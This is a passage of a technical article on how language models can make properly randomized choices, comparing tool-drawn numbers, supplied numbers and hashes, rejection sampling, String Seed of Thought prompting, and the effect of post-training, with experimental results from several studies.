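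Each choice needs its own random draw. Suppose the guard of the two storerooms also has to choose when to start, early with probability 0.7 and late otherwise. If he uses the same number and the same cut point for both choices, he is in room A on exactly the nights when he starts early. Each choice still has the right frequency, but a thief who sees when he arrives can tell which room is empty.

### Costs in time, tokens and money

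Drawing a number takes almost no computing time. Most of the delay with a dedicated tool comes from the extra turn, in which the model writes a request, waits for the reply and then continues. A code interpreter adds the time to write the program and to start or restore a container.

Drawing a number with a tool uses few tokens for a single decision, but many more than a bare answer. In one sample response in Anthropic's documentation, a request that ran code once used 105 input tokens and 239 output tokens. Answering with only a letter takes one output token. A model that reasons at length before answering already uses far more than one, so a draw adds proportionally less.

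Providers may also charge for the sandbox. Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* lists prices from $0.03 per session for the smallest container to $1.92 for the largest. At the lower price, 1,000 decisions in separate sessions would cost $30 plus any token charges, while decisions in the same session share one fee. OpenAI also lists a rate limit of 100 requests a minute for each organisation. Anthropic bills for execution time, except when the request includes its current web search or web fetch tool.

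Gu and colleagues consider generating and running new code for every sample too resource-intensive for an agent that has to randomize often. Drawing a batch of numbers in advance means running code less often, but it puts future draws in the model's context, where the model can see them before it has settled on how to map numbers to choices. The surrounding software can avoid the extra turn for running code by drawing a fresh number for each decision and putting it in the prompt.

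## Turning a supplied random number, nonce or hash into a choice

The surrounding software can draw the random number itself and add a line such as "Random number for this decision: 0.64" to the prompt. The model then only has to map the number to a choice, for example A if the number is below 0.7. This takes one turn, works with models that can't call tools, and prevents the model from asking for a second number. In Misaki and Akiba's technique, by contrast, the model invents a random string itself.

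The weakness of supplying a random number is that the model sees it before settling on how numbers map to choices, so the prompt should state the probabilities and the mapping. If the model has to work out the probabilities itself, the software can make two calls. In the first, the model writes down its probabilities and cut points, and in the second it gets the number.

### Converting a uniform number

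Gu and colleagues tested the mapping step on its own. Each prompt contained a random number between 0 and 1 and asked for one sample from a named distribution, with no advice on how to use the number. Given 0.6394 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B divided the range into seven equal parts and chose the fifth colour, purple. It then checked the answer by multiplying 0.6394 by 7 and dropping the fraction, which gives 4, the fifth colour when counting from 0.

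To see how large a model has to be, they ran six sizes of Qwen3 on two targets, the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability and a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the p-value of a goodness-of-fit test, which is the chance that correct sampling would fit the target at least as badly. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

| Qwen3 size (billions of parameters) | Ten equal digits | Gaussian |
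|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | almost 0 |
| 1.7 | 0.0002 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.23 | almost 0 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four larger models have exactly the same p-value on the digits, 0.23, most likely because all four received the same list of numbers and converted it correctly. If so, the p-value reflects the list rather than the models. The printed examples, 0.6394 and 0.0250, fit this explanation because they are the first two numbers that Python's generator produces from seed 42. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters seem to make almost no mistakes when they sort a number into ten equal ranges.

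The Gaussian is harder because the model has to find the point with a fraction u of the bell curve's area to its left, where u is the supplied number. No simple formula gives this point, so the model has to approximate it. A choice among a few actions doesn't need this approximation, but it usually needs unequal ranges. Gu and colleagues also tested these, with probabilities of 0.2 for left, 0.4 for right, 0.3 for up and 0.1 for down. Given 0.337, Qwen3-32B added up the probabilities in order, found that the number lay between 0.2 and 0.6, and answered "right". Over many calls, the frequencies of its answers came close to the target probabilities.

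Gemini 3.0 Pro made a two-stage choice with a single number. The target was a mixture of two Gaussians with weights 0.4 and 0.6. Given 0.6394, the model picked the second Gaussian because the number was above 0.4. It then rescaled what was left,

(0.6394 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 0.399,

and used 0.399 to sample from that Gaussian. This is sound, because a uniform number that happens to fall between 0.4 and 1 is still uniform within that range. The guard who has to choose both a room and a starting time could do the same. A draw of 0.64 sends him to A, and 0.64/0.7 ≈ 0.91 then tells him to start late.

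Gu and colleagues warn that models may fail at more complex conversions. They also think the method takes too much computation for an agent that samples often, because the model reasons through the conversion every time.

### Simulating a generator from a supplied seed

The software can also supply a seed and leave the model to generate the number. Gu and colleagues printed the code of a small generator in the prompt, added a seed, and told the model to work out the result without running any code. The generator keeps one number, its state, which starts as the seed. It updates the state by the rule

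new state = (1103515245 × state + 12345) mod 2147483648,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The last digit of the new state is the random digit. For seed 1000, the new state is 1856145921 and the digit is 1.

Each seed has one right answer, so Gu and colleagues could mark every reply right or wrong. Qwen3 got 21.3 percent of the digits right with 1.7 billion parameters, 92.6 percent with 4 billion and 97.5 percent with 8 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94.3 percent. Guessing would get 10 percent. The results were similar for decimal numbers between 0 and 1, where an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the right one.

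Gaussian samples broke the method, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than 5 percent of them right. A Gaussian sample needs two random numbers, so the model has to update the state twice. The first update multiplies the ten-digit constant by a four-digit seed. The second multiplies it by the new state, which usually has nine or ten digits. In one example Gemini 2.5 Pro had to multiply 1103515245 by 444797859:

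- its answer was 490,886,191,097,864,355;
- the correct product is 490,841,218,349,860,455.

This generator keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2147483648. Getting the first four digits right would be good enough in most calculations, but here an error in the later digits changes the remainder completely.

Even when the model does the arithmetic correctly, all the randomness comes from the seed, so the software might as well draw the final number and put that in the prompt.

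### Consecutive seeds

The choice of seeds matters too. Gu and colleagues suggest numbering the calls and adding a constant. The seeds in their printed examples lie between 1000 and 2023, which fits 1,024 calls numbered from 1000. With this generator, consecutive seeds give results that alternate between odd and even. The derivation that follows is independent arithmetic on the constants in their prompt, not a finding of theirs:

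- The multiplier, 1103515245, is odd, so multiplying by it leaves an odd seed odd and an even seed even.
- The increment, 12345, is odd, so adding it turns odd into even and even into odd.
- The modulus, 2147483648, is even, so taking the remainder subtracts an even number and changes nothing.

The result therefore always has the opposite parity to the seed, as in two of the printed examples, where seed 1000 gives the digit 1 and seed 1035 gives the digit 2. For a choice between two options, the code takes the remainder after division by 2, so seeds 1001, 1002, 1003 and 1004 give 0, 1, 0, 1. The two options come up equally often, but an opponent who has seen one choice can predict all the others.

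The ten digits are almost as regular. Seeds 1000 to 1009 give 1, 8, 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 6, and the next ten seeds also give each digit once. If 0 to 6 means A, each block of ten contains exactly seven As. This regularity probably explains why Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a p-value of 1.00 on the digits in this test, because independent random digits rarely fit their target that well. Drawing each seed from the operating system instead would remove the pattern.

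### Verbalized rejection sampling

In another technique the software supplies a coin toss instead of a number. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted it from rejection sampling, a standard method that draws candidates from a simple distribution and discards some of them so that the rest follow the target. For a target of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, it works like this:

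1. The software tosses a fair coin to propose A or B.
2. It sends the model a prompt with the target probabilities, the proposed action and the fact that a fair coin produced the proposal.
3. The model reasons in writing and answers T to accept the proposal or F to reject it.
4. If the model accepts, the proposed action is the choice. If it rejects, the software tosses the coin again and sends a new prompt.

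The model should accept an action x with probability

P(x) / (M × Q(x)),

where P is the target distribution, Q is the coin's distribution and M is the largest value of P/Q. Here M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should accept every A, because 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1, and should accept B with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.43. Of 100 proposals it would accept about 50 As and 21 Bs, which is a 70/30 split. A choice takes M calls on average, so 1.4 calls for this target and at most 2 for any choice between two actions.

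The model can accept every A without randomness, but it must accept 43 percent of the Bs at random, and models are bad at this kind of task. Even so, the technique helped all four models that Xiao and colleagues tested: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. They used 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, collected 100 choices for each, and added up the total variation distances. Llama's sum was 19.8 when it chose directly and 6.1 with the technique. Always picking the likelier option gives a sum of 25, and a perfect randomizer would score about 3 because of chance variation. In most combinations of model and wording, the technique cut the sum by more than half.

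Most of the gain seems to come from the coin rather than the prompt. To test this, Xiao and colleagues removed the coin by always proposing the same option, and varied the target so that the correct acceptance probability covered the range from 0 to 1. Llama's sum was then 11.9, better than when choosing directly, but Llama had often calculated the acceptance probability wrongly by leaving out M. When the prompt told it to include M, it calculated correctly and its sum rose to 18.5, nearly as bad as choosing directly. With the coin in place, the same instruction only raised the sum from 6.1 to 7.4.

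Xiao and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If the model always accepts the likelier action when it should, and its acceptance rate for the other action is off by at most c, the total variation distance is at most

k × c / (1 − k × c), with k = M × Q(less likely action).

For the 0.7/0.3 target, k is 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, so an acceptance rate that is off by 0.1 moves the final frequencies by at most 0.075.

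The coin helps even a model with no randomness of its own. Suppose a model accepts a proposed action only when the correct acceptance probability is above one half. For targets between one third and two thirds, it accepts whichever action the coin proposes, so the result is 50/50. For more extreme targets, including 0.7, it always ends up with the likelier action. Its sum over the 101 targets would be about 14, which is far better than 25 but still poor. The newer models Foster tested were almost this deterministic when they chose directly after reasoning, so they may gain less from the technique than Llama did.

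In one log with a target of 0.75, Llama correctly calculated that it should accept the less likely option with probability one third, then wrote that it needed a uniform random number to decide. Software that can toss a coin can also supply that number, and then a single call is enough. Xiao and colleagues answer that they want to know what models can do in language alone, and that ordinary sampling programs also start from outside randomness. They see a future use for the method when a target exists only as a description or a set of examples. A model can sometimes judge whether a sample fits such a target, even without stated probabilities to compare a random number with.

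### Deriving the number from a hash

The software can also calculate a number for each decision from a secret key. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random, and the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated output. The recipe has four steps:

1. Get a long random key from the operating system once, and keep it secret.
2. For each decision, hash the key together with an identifier for the decision and an identifier for the copy of the model.
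3. Read the first 48 bits of the output as a whole number and divide it by 2⁴⁸, which gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1.
4. Put that number in the prompt along with the mapping.

In Python, steps 2 and 3 are:

```
import hmac, hashlib
message = "decision=4817;copy=3".encode()
digest = hmac.new(key, message, hashlib.sha256).digest()
u = int.from_bytes(digest[:6], "big") / 2**48
```

SHA-256 is the hash function, and HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a message. An output that begins a3d70a3d70a3 in hexadecimal (base 16) gives 0.64, so the choice is A. Without the labels in the message, decision 12 for copy 3 and decision 1 for copy 23 would both become "123" and get the same number.

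With this recipe, the software doesn't need to store any generator state, and anyone who has the key can check the numbers afterwards. Sending the same decision again after a crash gives the same number, so nobody can get a new draw by retrying. But if the software accidentally reuses an identifier for a new decision, that decision gets the old number.

The software should compute the hash, not the model. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a model may have memorized the hash of a common string such as "hello", but it can't calculate one for a new input. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b work through MD5, an older and simpler hash function, using tools. One short input takes 64 rounds, each of which depends on the round before, and the model needed 196 tool calls. In the main test, ordinary code did all the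 arithmetic, and the model only had to call the tools in the right order and carry four numbers from one call to the next.

With the better of two providers, 34 of 105 sessions produced a hash, and 21 of those hashes were correct. Some of the other sessions were development runs that Pai and Xian had stopped. Pai and Xian, who work at a start-up, are optimistic about the result. A model that got each step right 99 percent of the time would complete all 196 steps correctly only 14 percent of the time, so 21 correct hashes in 34 completed runs is an achievement, but the method is still far too unreliable for drawing random numbers. The HMAC recipe is also longer, with four passes of 64 rounds for a short message and eight numbers to carry forward instead of four.

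A wrong hash is hard to notice because it looks as random as the right one. In one test in *Think Fast* (2026), models compute chains of simple hash functions without written reasoning, and small errors at one step lead to very different final outputs. A model can still turn a wrong hash into an action, but the action then depends on the model's mistakes, which may favour some outputs. An auditor who recomputes the hash will also get a different number.

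### The bias from taking a remainder

A common shortcut is to take a random byte, divide it by 10 and use the remainder, with 0 to 6 meaning A. A byte has 256 equally likely values, from 0 to 255, and 256 is not a multiple of 10. Each remainder from 0 to 5 comes from 26 of these values, and each remainder from 6 to 9 comes from 25. The probability of A is therefore

(6 × 26 + 25) / 256 = 181/256 ≈ 0.707.

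This error is small and would take about 17,000 draws to show up clearly. It grows when the divisor is large compared with the range of values. If someone divides the byte by 100 to get finer steps, and remainders of 0 to 69 mean A, the probability of A rises to 196/256, or 76.6 percent. A single hexadecimal digit has only 16 values, so taking its remainder after division by 10 gives A a probability of 13/16, or 81 percent.

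One remedy is to discard any byte from 250 to 255 and take another. That leaves 250 possible values, of which exactly 175 map to A. The other remedy is to use many more bits, as the hash recipe does. With 2⁴⁸ possible values, the rounding error at the cut point is negligible.

### Who can predict or steer the choice

Software often uses a value it already has as the nonce, such as a request number, a timestamp or an identifier from the other side's message. Suppose the guard's software hashes such a value without a secret key and maps the result to a room.

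If the nonce is public, the thief can do the same calculation and learn where the guard will be. He then gets 4.2 a night on average, as much as he got from the guard who repeated a fixed cycle. This problem also arises when a model chooses which of four servers to inspect. When Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to inspect each server equally often, each model left at least one almost unwatched, so an attacker would succeed in 96.6 to 99.9 percent of attempts. A model that inspected the servers exactly equally often but used a public nonce would do even worse, because the attacker could succeed every time. A public value is safe only if nobody can know it until the opponent has committed to a move.

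If the software reuses a nonce, it repeats the choice, even with a secret key, because the same key and nonce give the same hash. A thief who saw what the guard did the first time can predict the repeat without calculating anything.

An opponent who can choose the nonce can control where the guard goes. The thief tries values on his own computer until he finds one that sends the guard to B, which takes 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 attempts on average. He submits that value and robs A for 7 every night. Including a secret key in the hash prevents this search, because he can no longer calculate the hash himself. He could still submit values, see where the guard goes and resubmit one that worked, so the software should also hash a unique identifier that it generates for each decision.

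The owner of the key can cheat as well. A tax authority that selects audits by hash could try one key after another until a friend's company escapes. To rule this out, the authority can commit to a value in advance:

1. The authority picks a long random value r and publishes its hash.
2. An outside party then publishes a value s of its own.
3. The authority hashes r, s and the case number together, scales the result to a number between 0 and 1, and uses that number to decide whether to audit.
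4. Once secrecy no longer matters, it publishes r. Anyone can check that r matches the published hash, and can recalculate the number.

The authority can't switch to a different r after seeing s, because it would have to find another value with the same hash, which is practically impossible. The outside party can't steer the result because it doesn't know r when it picks s. Without s, the authority could try many values of r before publishing anything, until one gave the result it wanted. r also has to be long, because if it were a number between 1 and 1,000, anyone could find it by hashing all the possibilities. The authority can still refuse to publish r when the result is inconvenient, so the rules have to set a penalty for that beforehand.

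## Making randomness by written reasoning alone

Without a tool or a supplied number, the token sampler is the only source of randomness left. It adds little randomness when the model answers with only a letter, but more when the model writes a string of arbitrary characters, because at many points several characters are plausible. String Seed of Thought, a prompting technique that Misaki and Akiba proposed in October 2025, therefore has the model write a random-looking string first and then calculate its choice from the string.

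The prompt tells the model to write a string that looks complex and unguessable, work out a choice from it in writing, and then answer. The model must use the whole string but can choose how. A two-sentence version of the prompt worked about as well on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model still has to write out the calculation, because a reasoning model may otherwise make up a result without using the string.

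### From a string to a choice

The simplest method is to add up character codes. Every character on a keyboard has a standard number, its ASCII code. Suppose the target is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the model writes `k7#Qz2`. The codes are

107 + 55 + 35 + 81 + 122 + 50 = 450.

The remainder after division by 10 is 0. If remainders of 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B, the model answers A. If the final 2 were an m (code 109), the sum would be 509, the remainder would be 9, and the model would answer B.

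For a fair coin, the model divides the sum by 2, so it only has to work out whether the sum is odd. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 32-character string `7fG2#kL9!pY4@zR6%vD1*sN0&qX5$wT8`, correctly counted 13 odd codes and answered tails.

A sum ignores the order of the characters, so `k7` and `7k` give the same result. A rolling hash takes the order into account. It keeps a running value and updates it at each character:

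new value = (old value × base + character code) mod N,

where "mod" again means the remainder after division. For a target of 0.3 for heads and 0.7 for tails, DeepSeek-R1 used a base of 256 and an N of 100, with values below 30 meaning heads. Its string was `8sD$kF3!pL9@zG2#rH4%tJ6&uK0*oM1`. The first character has code 56, so the value starts at 56. The second has code 115, and 56 × 256 + 115 = 14,451 leaves 51. The third gives 24. After all 31 characters the value was 29, so the answer was heads, and every step checks out.

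The base of 256 was a slightly unlucky choice, though Misaki and Akiba don't discuss this. Both 256 and 100 are multiples of 4, so the final value's remainder when divided by 4 depends only on the last character. Even if the rest of the string were random, the probability of heads would be 0.32 after some last characters and 0.28 after others. With two equal options and N = 2, the last character alone would determine the choice. A base such as 31, which shares no factor with 100 or 2, avoids the problem.

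Misaki and Akiba used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 1,200 of DeepSeek-R1's responses by method. DeepSeek-R1 mostly added up character codes when the options were equally likely and often switched to a rolling hash when they weren't.

### Why many slightly random characters make a nearly fair choice

Suppose each character a model writes has an odd code with probability 0.8. A choice based on whether one code is odd or even would then be split 80/20. The sum of two codes is even if both are odd or both are even, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. With three characters, the sum is odd with probability 0.608. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.6 with one character to 0.36 with two and 0.216 with three, and each further character multiplies it by 0.6. After ten characters it is 0.006, so the choice is split about 50.3 to 49.7.

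An observer can predict whether the sum is odd only by being right about every character or wrong about an even number of them. With ten characters, being fairly sure of each one doesn't help much. If one character is fair and independent of the others, the sum's parity is fair too, however predictable the rest are.

Misaki and Akiba prove a bound for this method. For M equally likely options, with M a prime number, and a string of n independent characters, the total variation distance between the observed answers and the target is at most

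½ × √(M − 1) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ) + sampling error.

Here d₁ is the distance between the first character's remainder after division by M and a perfectly even spread, and so on for the other characters. With two options, ten characters and a distance of 0.3 for each, the first term is

0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.003.

The sampling error depends only on the number of answers counted. For a fair coin and 100 answers, it is about 0.14 at 95 percent confidence, even for a perfect generator, so 100 answers are far too few to confirm the 0.003.

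The first term shrinks only if most characters have a distance below 0.5. A character at 0.5 leaves the term unchanged, and above 0.5 the term grows with the length of the string. Suppose there are 11 options and each character's remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The distance is then 7/11, or 0.64, and for 20 characters the first term is nearly 200. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here, even though the sum of 20 such characters is within about 0.01 of even.

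For a 0.7/0.3 target, the model can divide the sum of the character codes by 10 and assign seven of the ten possible remainders to A. But this can fail in another way because 10 is not prime. If a model wrote only characters with even codes, the sum would always be even. Remainders 0, 2, 4 and 6 would give A and only 8 would give B, so A would have a probability of 0.8 no matter how long the string was. The general version of the bound therefore has a term for every divisor of M above 1.

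### How random the strings are

The bound also assumes that the characters are independent, but a language model generates each one based on those before it. Misaki and Akiba tested this assumption on 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, averaging 45 characters. For pairs of characters up to three places apart, they measured how far the remainders of the character codes were from being independent. The distances were small, from 0.004 to 0.065.

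However, checking pairs that close together can miss longer patterns, and DeepSeek-R1's strings contain such patterns. The string for the fair coin contains `!pY4@z`, the one for the 0.3/0.7 coin contains `!pL9@z`, and a third, from a creative-writing task, contains `!pL@3z`. The first string has nine digits, mostly four places apart, and none repeats. Nine independent random digits would all differ only about four times in a thousand.

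This habit reduces the randomness of a sum. If a string contains each of the ten digits exactly once, their codes add up to the same total in any order, so those ten characters add no randomness. A rolling hash recovers some of it because it depends on the order of the characters.

Misaki and Akiba have a second theorem that does without independence. It requires that each character in the alphabet always has at least some small probability δ of coming next, whatever came before it. It also replaces the sum with a hash function picked at random from a family in which two different strings rarely get the same output. The first term becomes

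√M / (2ε) × c^(n/2), with c = (1 − (A − 1)δ)² + (A − 1)δ²,

where A is the number of characters in the alphabet and ε is the chance of picking an unlucky function. With 64 characters and δ = 0.005, the model could give a favourite character a probability of up to 0.685 at every step. For ten options, a string of 32 characters and ε = 0.01, the term is still only about 0.0009.

The theorem covers a function that somebody chooses at random beforehand. In practice the model chooses its own function, usually after writing the string, and the base-256 example shows that it can choose a poor one. DeepSeek-R1's strings also only roughly meet the condition on δ.

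### Five models and five targets

Misaki and Akiba tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The targets were a fair coin, a 30/70 coin, an even choice among rock, paper and scissors, a 10/20/70 split of the same three, and nine number words, eight with probability 0.08 and one with 0.36. They collected ten sets of 100 answers for each combination and did the same with a pseudo-random number generator. The comparison prompt also had the model reason before it answered, so the two prompts differ mainly in the string.

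The table gives average total variation distances for two of the targets.

| | 30/70 coin, no string | 30/70 coin, with string | Nine words, no string | Nine words, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |

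The generator scored 0.040 on the coin and 0.128 on the nine words, only because of chance variation in 100 answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came about as close. GPT-4o and o4-mini improved greatly but kept a clear bias. Across all five targets, the string brought the answers closer to the target in 24 of the 25 combinations.

A model could match the generator in this test and still have a small bias. On the 30/70 coin, a steady error of two percentage points would raise the expected score only from about 0.037 to 0.040, far too little to notice in ten repetitions. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so anyone using a newer one should test it separately.

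Misaki and Akiba then gave DeepSeek-R1 between 2 and 64 options, labeled with ordinary English words. In half the tests, the words were equally likely. In the other half, one word had a probability of 0.5 and the rest shared the remainder, except that with two words the split was 75/25. String Seed of Thought stayed close to the generator throughout. It did better than raising the temperature, putting example draws in the prompt or showing the model its earlier choices.

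The next-best method used 50 paraphrases of the prompt and shuffled the options. It worked well for equal probabilities because it cancels the model's preference for particular positions or wordings. It did worse on unequal probabilities because shuffling doesn't help the model pick the less likely options at the right rate.

### Supplied strings

In a further test, ordinary software put a new random string in each prompt, and the model only had to convert it. This also helped, but on unequal targets DeepSeek-R1 did better with strings it had written itself. The software's strings are more random than the model's, so the shortfall must come from the conversion. Misaki and Akiba suggest that the model writes strings of a length and type it can easily handle, but they didn't test this. Supplying a ready-made number between 0 and 1 should avoid most of the difficulty, because the model wouldn't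 have to add anything up.

Misaki and Akiba also compared the techniques on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests with many good answers, such as naming a horse or writing a short fable. With String Seed of Thought, DeepSeek-R1's eight responses to a request contained 6.2 distinct answers on average, compared with 4.7 when the prompt just told it to vary its answers. A supplied string gave 6.0, and a random-number tool gave 5.7. The tool did poorly partly because DeepSeek-R1 often got the function's name or arguments wrong, a problem that Foster's newer models evidently didn't have.

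### Rock-paper-scissors against ten bots

Misaki and Akiba tested the technique against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs from a public collection. Each match had 100 games, with one point added for a win and one subtracted for a loss. The programs received every earlier move by both players, while the model received none.

With String Seed of Thought, the model's average score was close to zero, the best a player can guarantee in this game. The model scored lower with a prompt that omitted the string and told it to play the equilibrium strategy, and it lost consistently with one that merely told it to vary its moves.

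The test is less demanding than it sounds because the model never saw earlier moves, so one move couldn't depend on the last. The bots could only exploit a tendency to favour a particular move. Chance also shifts the average over ten such matches by about 2.6 points in either direction, so a slight preference could have gone undetected.

### How long the string and the reasoning should be

Longer strings carry more randomness but need more arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba told DeepSeek-R1 how many characters to write for the nine-word target, with these results:

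| Requested characters | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.446 |
| 16 | 0.222 |
| 24 | 0.141 |
| 32 | 0.151 |
| 40 | 0.191 |
| 64 | 0.244 |
| 128 | 0.264 |

Eight characters were hardly better than no string (0.458), and the best length was 24. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise at longer lengths to errors in the longer calculations. This is plausible, because the first term of either bound keeps shrinking as the string grows, provided the characters meet the bound's conditions.

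More reasoning also helped. A smaller model, s1.1-32B, picked whole numbers from 0 to 127 while software held its reasoning to a set length. Its picks became much more evenly distributed as that length grew from 512 to 30,000 tokens. Longer reasoning adds random sampling steps and also gives the model more room to calculate, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

In another test, the same model wrote 100 strings at temperature 0, with its earlier strings in the prompt. The strings were harder to compress when the model reasoned for longer. Misaki and Akiba take this to mean that reasoning can produce high-entropy strings without any randomness in the sampler. But a string can be hard to compress and still be entirely predictable, as the digits of π are. At temperature 0, anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt under identical conditions gets the same strings, so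 the technique still needs a random sampler to be unpredictable.

### Small models and lazy mappings

The technique can make a weak model worse. For models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, Misaki and Akiba report a different distance measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. On a fair coin, Qwen3-1.7B's divergence corresponds to a split of about 70/30 without a string and about 90/10 with one. Qwen3-4B also got worse on the fair coin and on the even three-way choice, though both models improved on the 30/70 coin.

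Model size is only part of the explanation. On the 30/70 coin, always answering tails gives a divergence of 0.117, and the generator's was 0.002. Qwen3-4B scored 0.042 with a string, while a version of the same size with extra training in reasoning matched the generator at 0.002.

QwQ-32B on the fair coin was the only combination in which a larger model got worse. Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 of its responses and found that 947 of the strings began with a 7. A fixed first character does no harm if the model adds up the whole string, because it shifts every sum by the same amount. But in 50 responses QwQ-32B used only the first character. In 45 of these the string began with 7, and in 43 of those 45 the result was tails.

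However, these responses account for a shift of only about two percentage points. QwQ-32B's distance was 0.066 with the string and 0.050 without it. With ten repetitions, chance could explain that difference. The lazy mapping would matter far more if a model used it every time. A prompt can prevent this mapping by specifying the calculation instead of letting the model choose one.

### Why drawing a single number in the head fails

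Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a written procedure much like String Seed of Thought. The model states the running totals of the probabilities, picks a number u between 0 and 1, and maps u to an option the same way it would map a number from a tool. Over five targets with 200 calls each, the average total variation distance was 0.48, barely better than the 0.52 for a plain request.

They also recorded the numbers that GPT-4o picked. A true uniform number has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

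| Target (%) | Mean of u | Standard deviation | Range of u | Answer matches u | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/20/20/20/20 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.87 | 37.5% | 0.70 |
| 50/50 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.12–0.74 | 99.5% | 0.44 |
| 70/30 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.23–0.65 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.12–0.82 | 97.5% | 0.46 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.12–0.65 | 20% | 0.49 |

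On the 70/30 target, GPT-4o applied the mapping correctly every time but always answered A because it never picked a number above 0.65. On two of the five-way targets, it failed in a different way, mostly giving answers that didn't match the number it had picked. Imagined draws helped the newer models Foster tested just as little.

Simulating a generator in writing fails in a similar way when the model chooses its own seed, because models favour certain seeds. Gu and colleagues mention this but give no figures. With the generator from their prompt, seed 42 always gives the digit 7. If a model picked 42 in 78 percent of calls, as GPT-4o does when asked for a number from 1 to 100, the digit would be 7 at least 78 percent of the time.

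The results probably differ because a single favoured number carries little randomness, while a long string carries a lot. The best evidence is that both studies tested GPT-4o, so the model's ability can't explain the difference. On a 70/30 split, Jang and colleagues' procedure left GPT-4o's distance from the target at 0.30, while String Seed of Thought reduced it from 0.30 to 0.108. The test of string lengths also supports this explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 improved very little with eight characters and a great deal with 24.

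But the two prompts differ in other ways, including how they turn the model's output into a choice. A cut-off at 0.7 treats all numbers from 0.23 to 0.65 the same, while a remainder after division would have used any variation among them. If GPT-4o's last decimals varied enough, even its single number might have given a fair choice.

The order of the steps differs too. In Jang and colleagues' procedure, the model states the ranges before it picks u, so the text already shows which answer each number leads to. In String Seed of Thought, it writes the string first, and only doing the sum reveals which answer the string leads to. The spread of GPT-4o's numbers depended on the target, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for the 70/30 target, 0.19 for the fair coin and 0.11 when Jang and colleagues asked for a random decimal with no target. If the model merely favoured a few numbers, the spread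 should have been about the same each time.

One of Misaki and Akiba's results also fits the simple explanation badly. They had DeepSeek-R1 use a string to produce decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1. In samples of 100, the largest gap between the observed and correct cumulative shares averaged 0.187 with a string and 0.220 without one, while a perfect generator would average about 0.087. The model's decimals were therefore clearly uneven despite the long string, even though it had matched the generator on a 30/70 coin. Evidently, a long string isn't enough if the model converts it badly.

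The explanation is therefore probably right, but these experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from the length of the string. Finding out would require varying only the string's length, with the same model, target and mapping, and then repeating the test with the mapping stated before the string and after it.

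## Training a model so that its answers match a distribution

If a model's answer tokens had the right probabilities, the token sampler would produce the mixture without a tool, supplied number or written procedure. Training can give the tokens those probabilities, but current models' training mostly does the opposite. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

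Jang and colleagues measured the effect of each post-training stage on OLMo-2, whose developers released the weights from every stage. They made 200 calls for each of five targets: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven five-way choices. The table shows the average total variation distance.

| Stage | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
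| After supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

The distance also rose in three other model families, from about 0.20 for the base models to between 0.34 and 0.54 after post-training. Longer training doesn't by itself increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens without instruction data, scored 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

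In another experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied the amount of instruction tuning by multiplying the difference between the tuned and base weights by a factor and adding the result to the base weights. A factor of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the released model, and 1.25 makes the change 25% larger. For OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning, the distance rose from 0.236 at 0 to 0.317 at 1 and 0.410 at 1.25. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.198 to 0.459 and then 0.519. The released Qwen2.5 model scored 0.540 in the direct comparison and 0.459 here, so small differences between these figures mean little.

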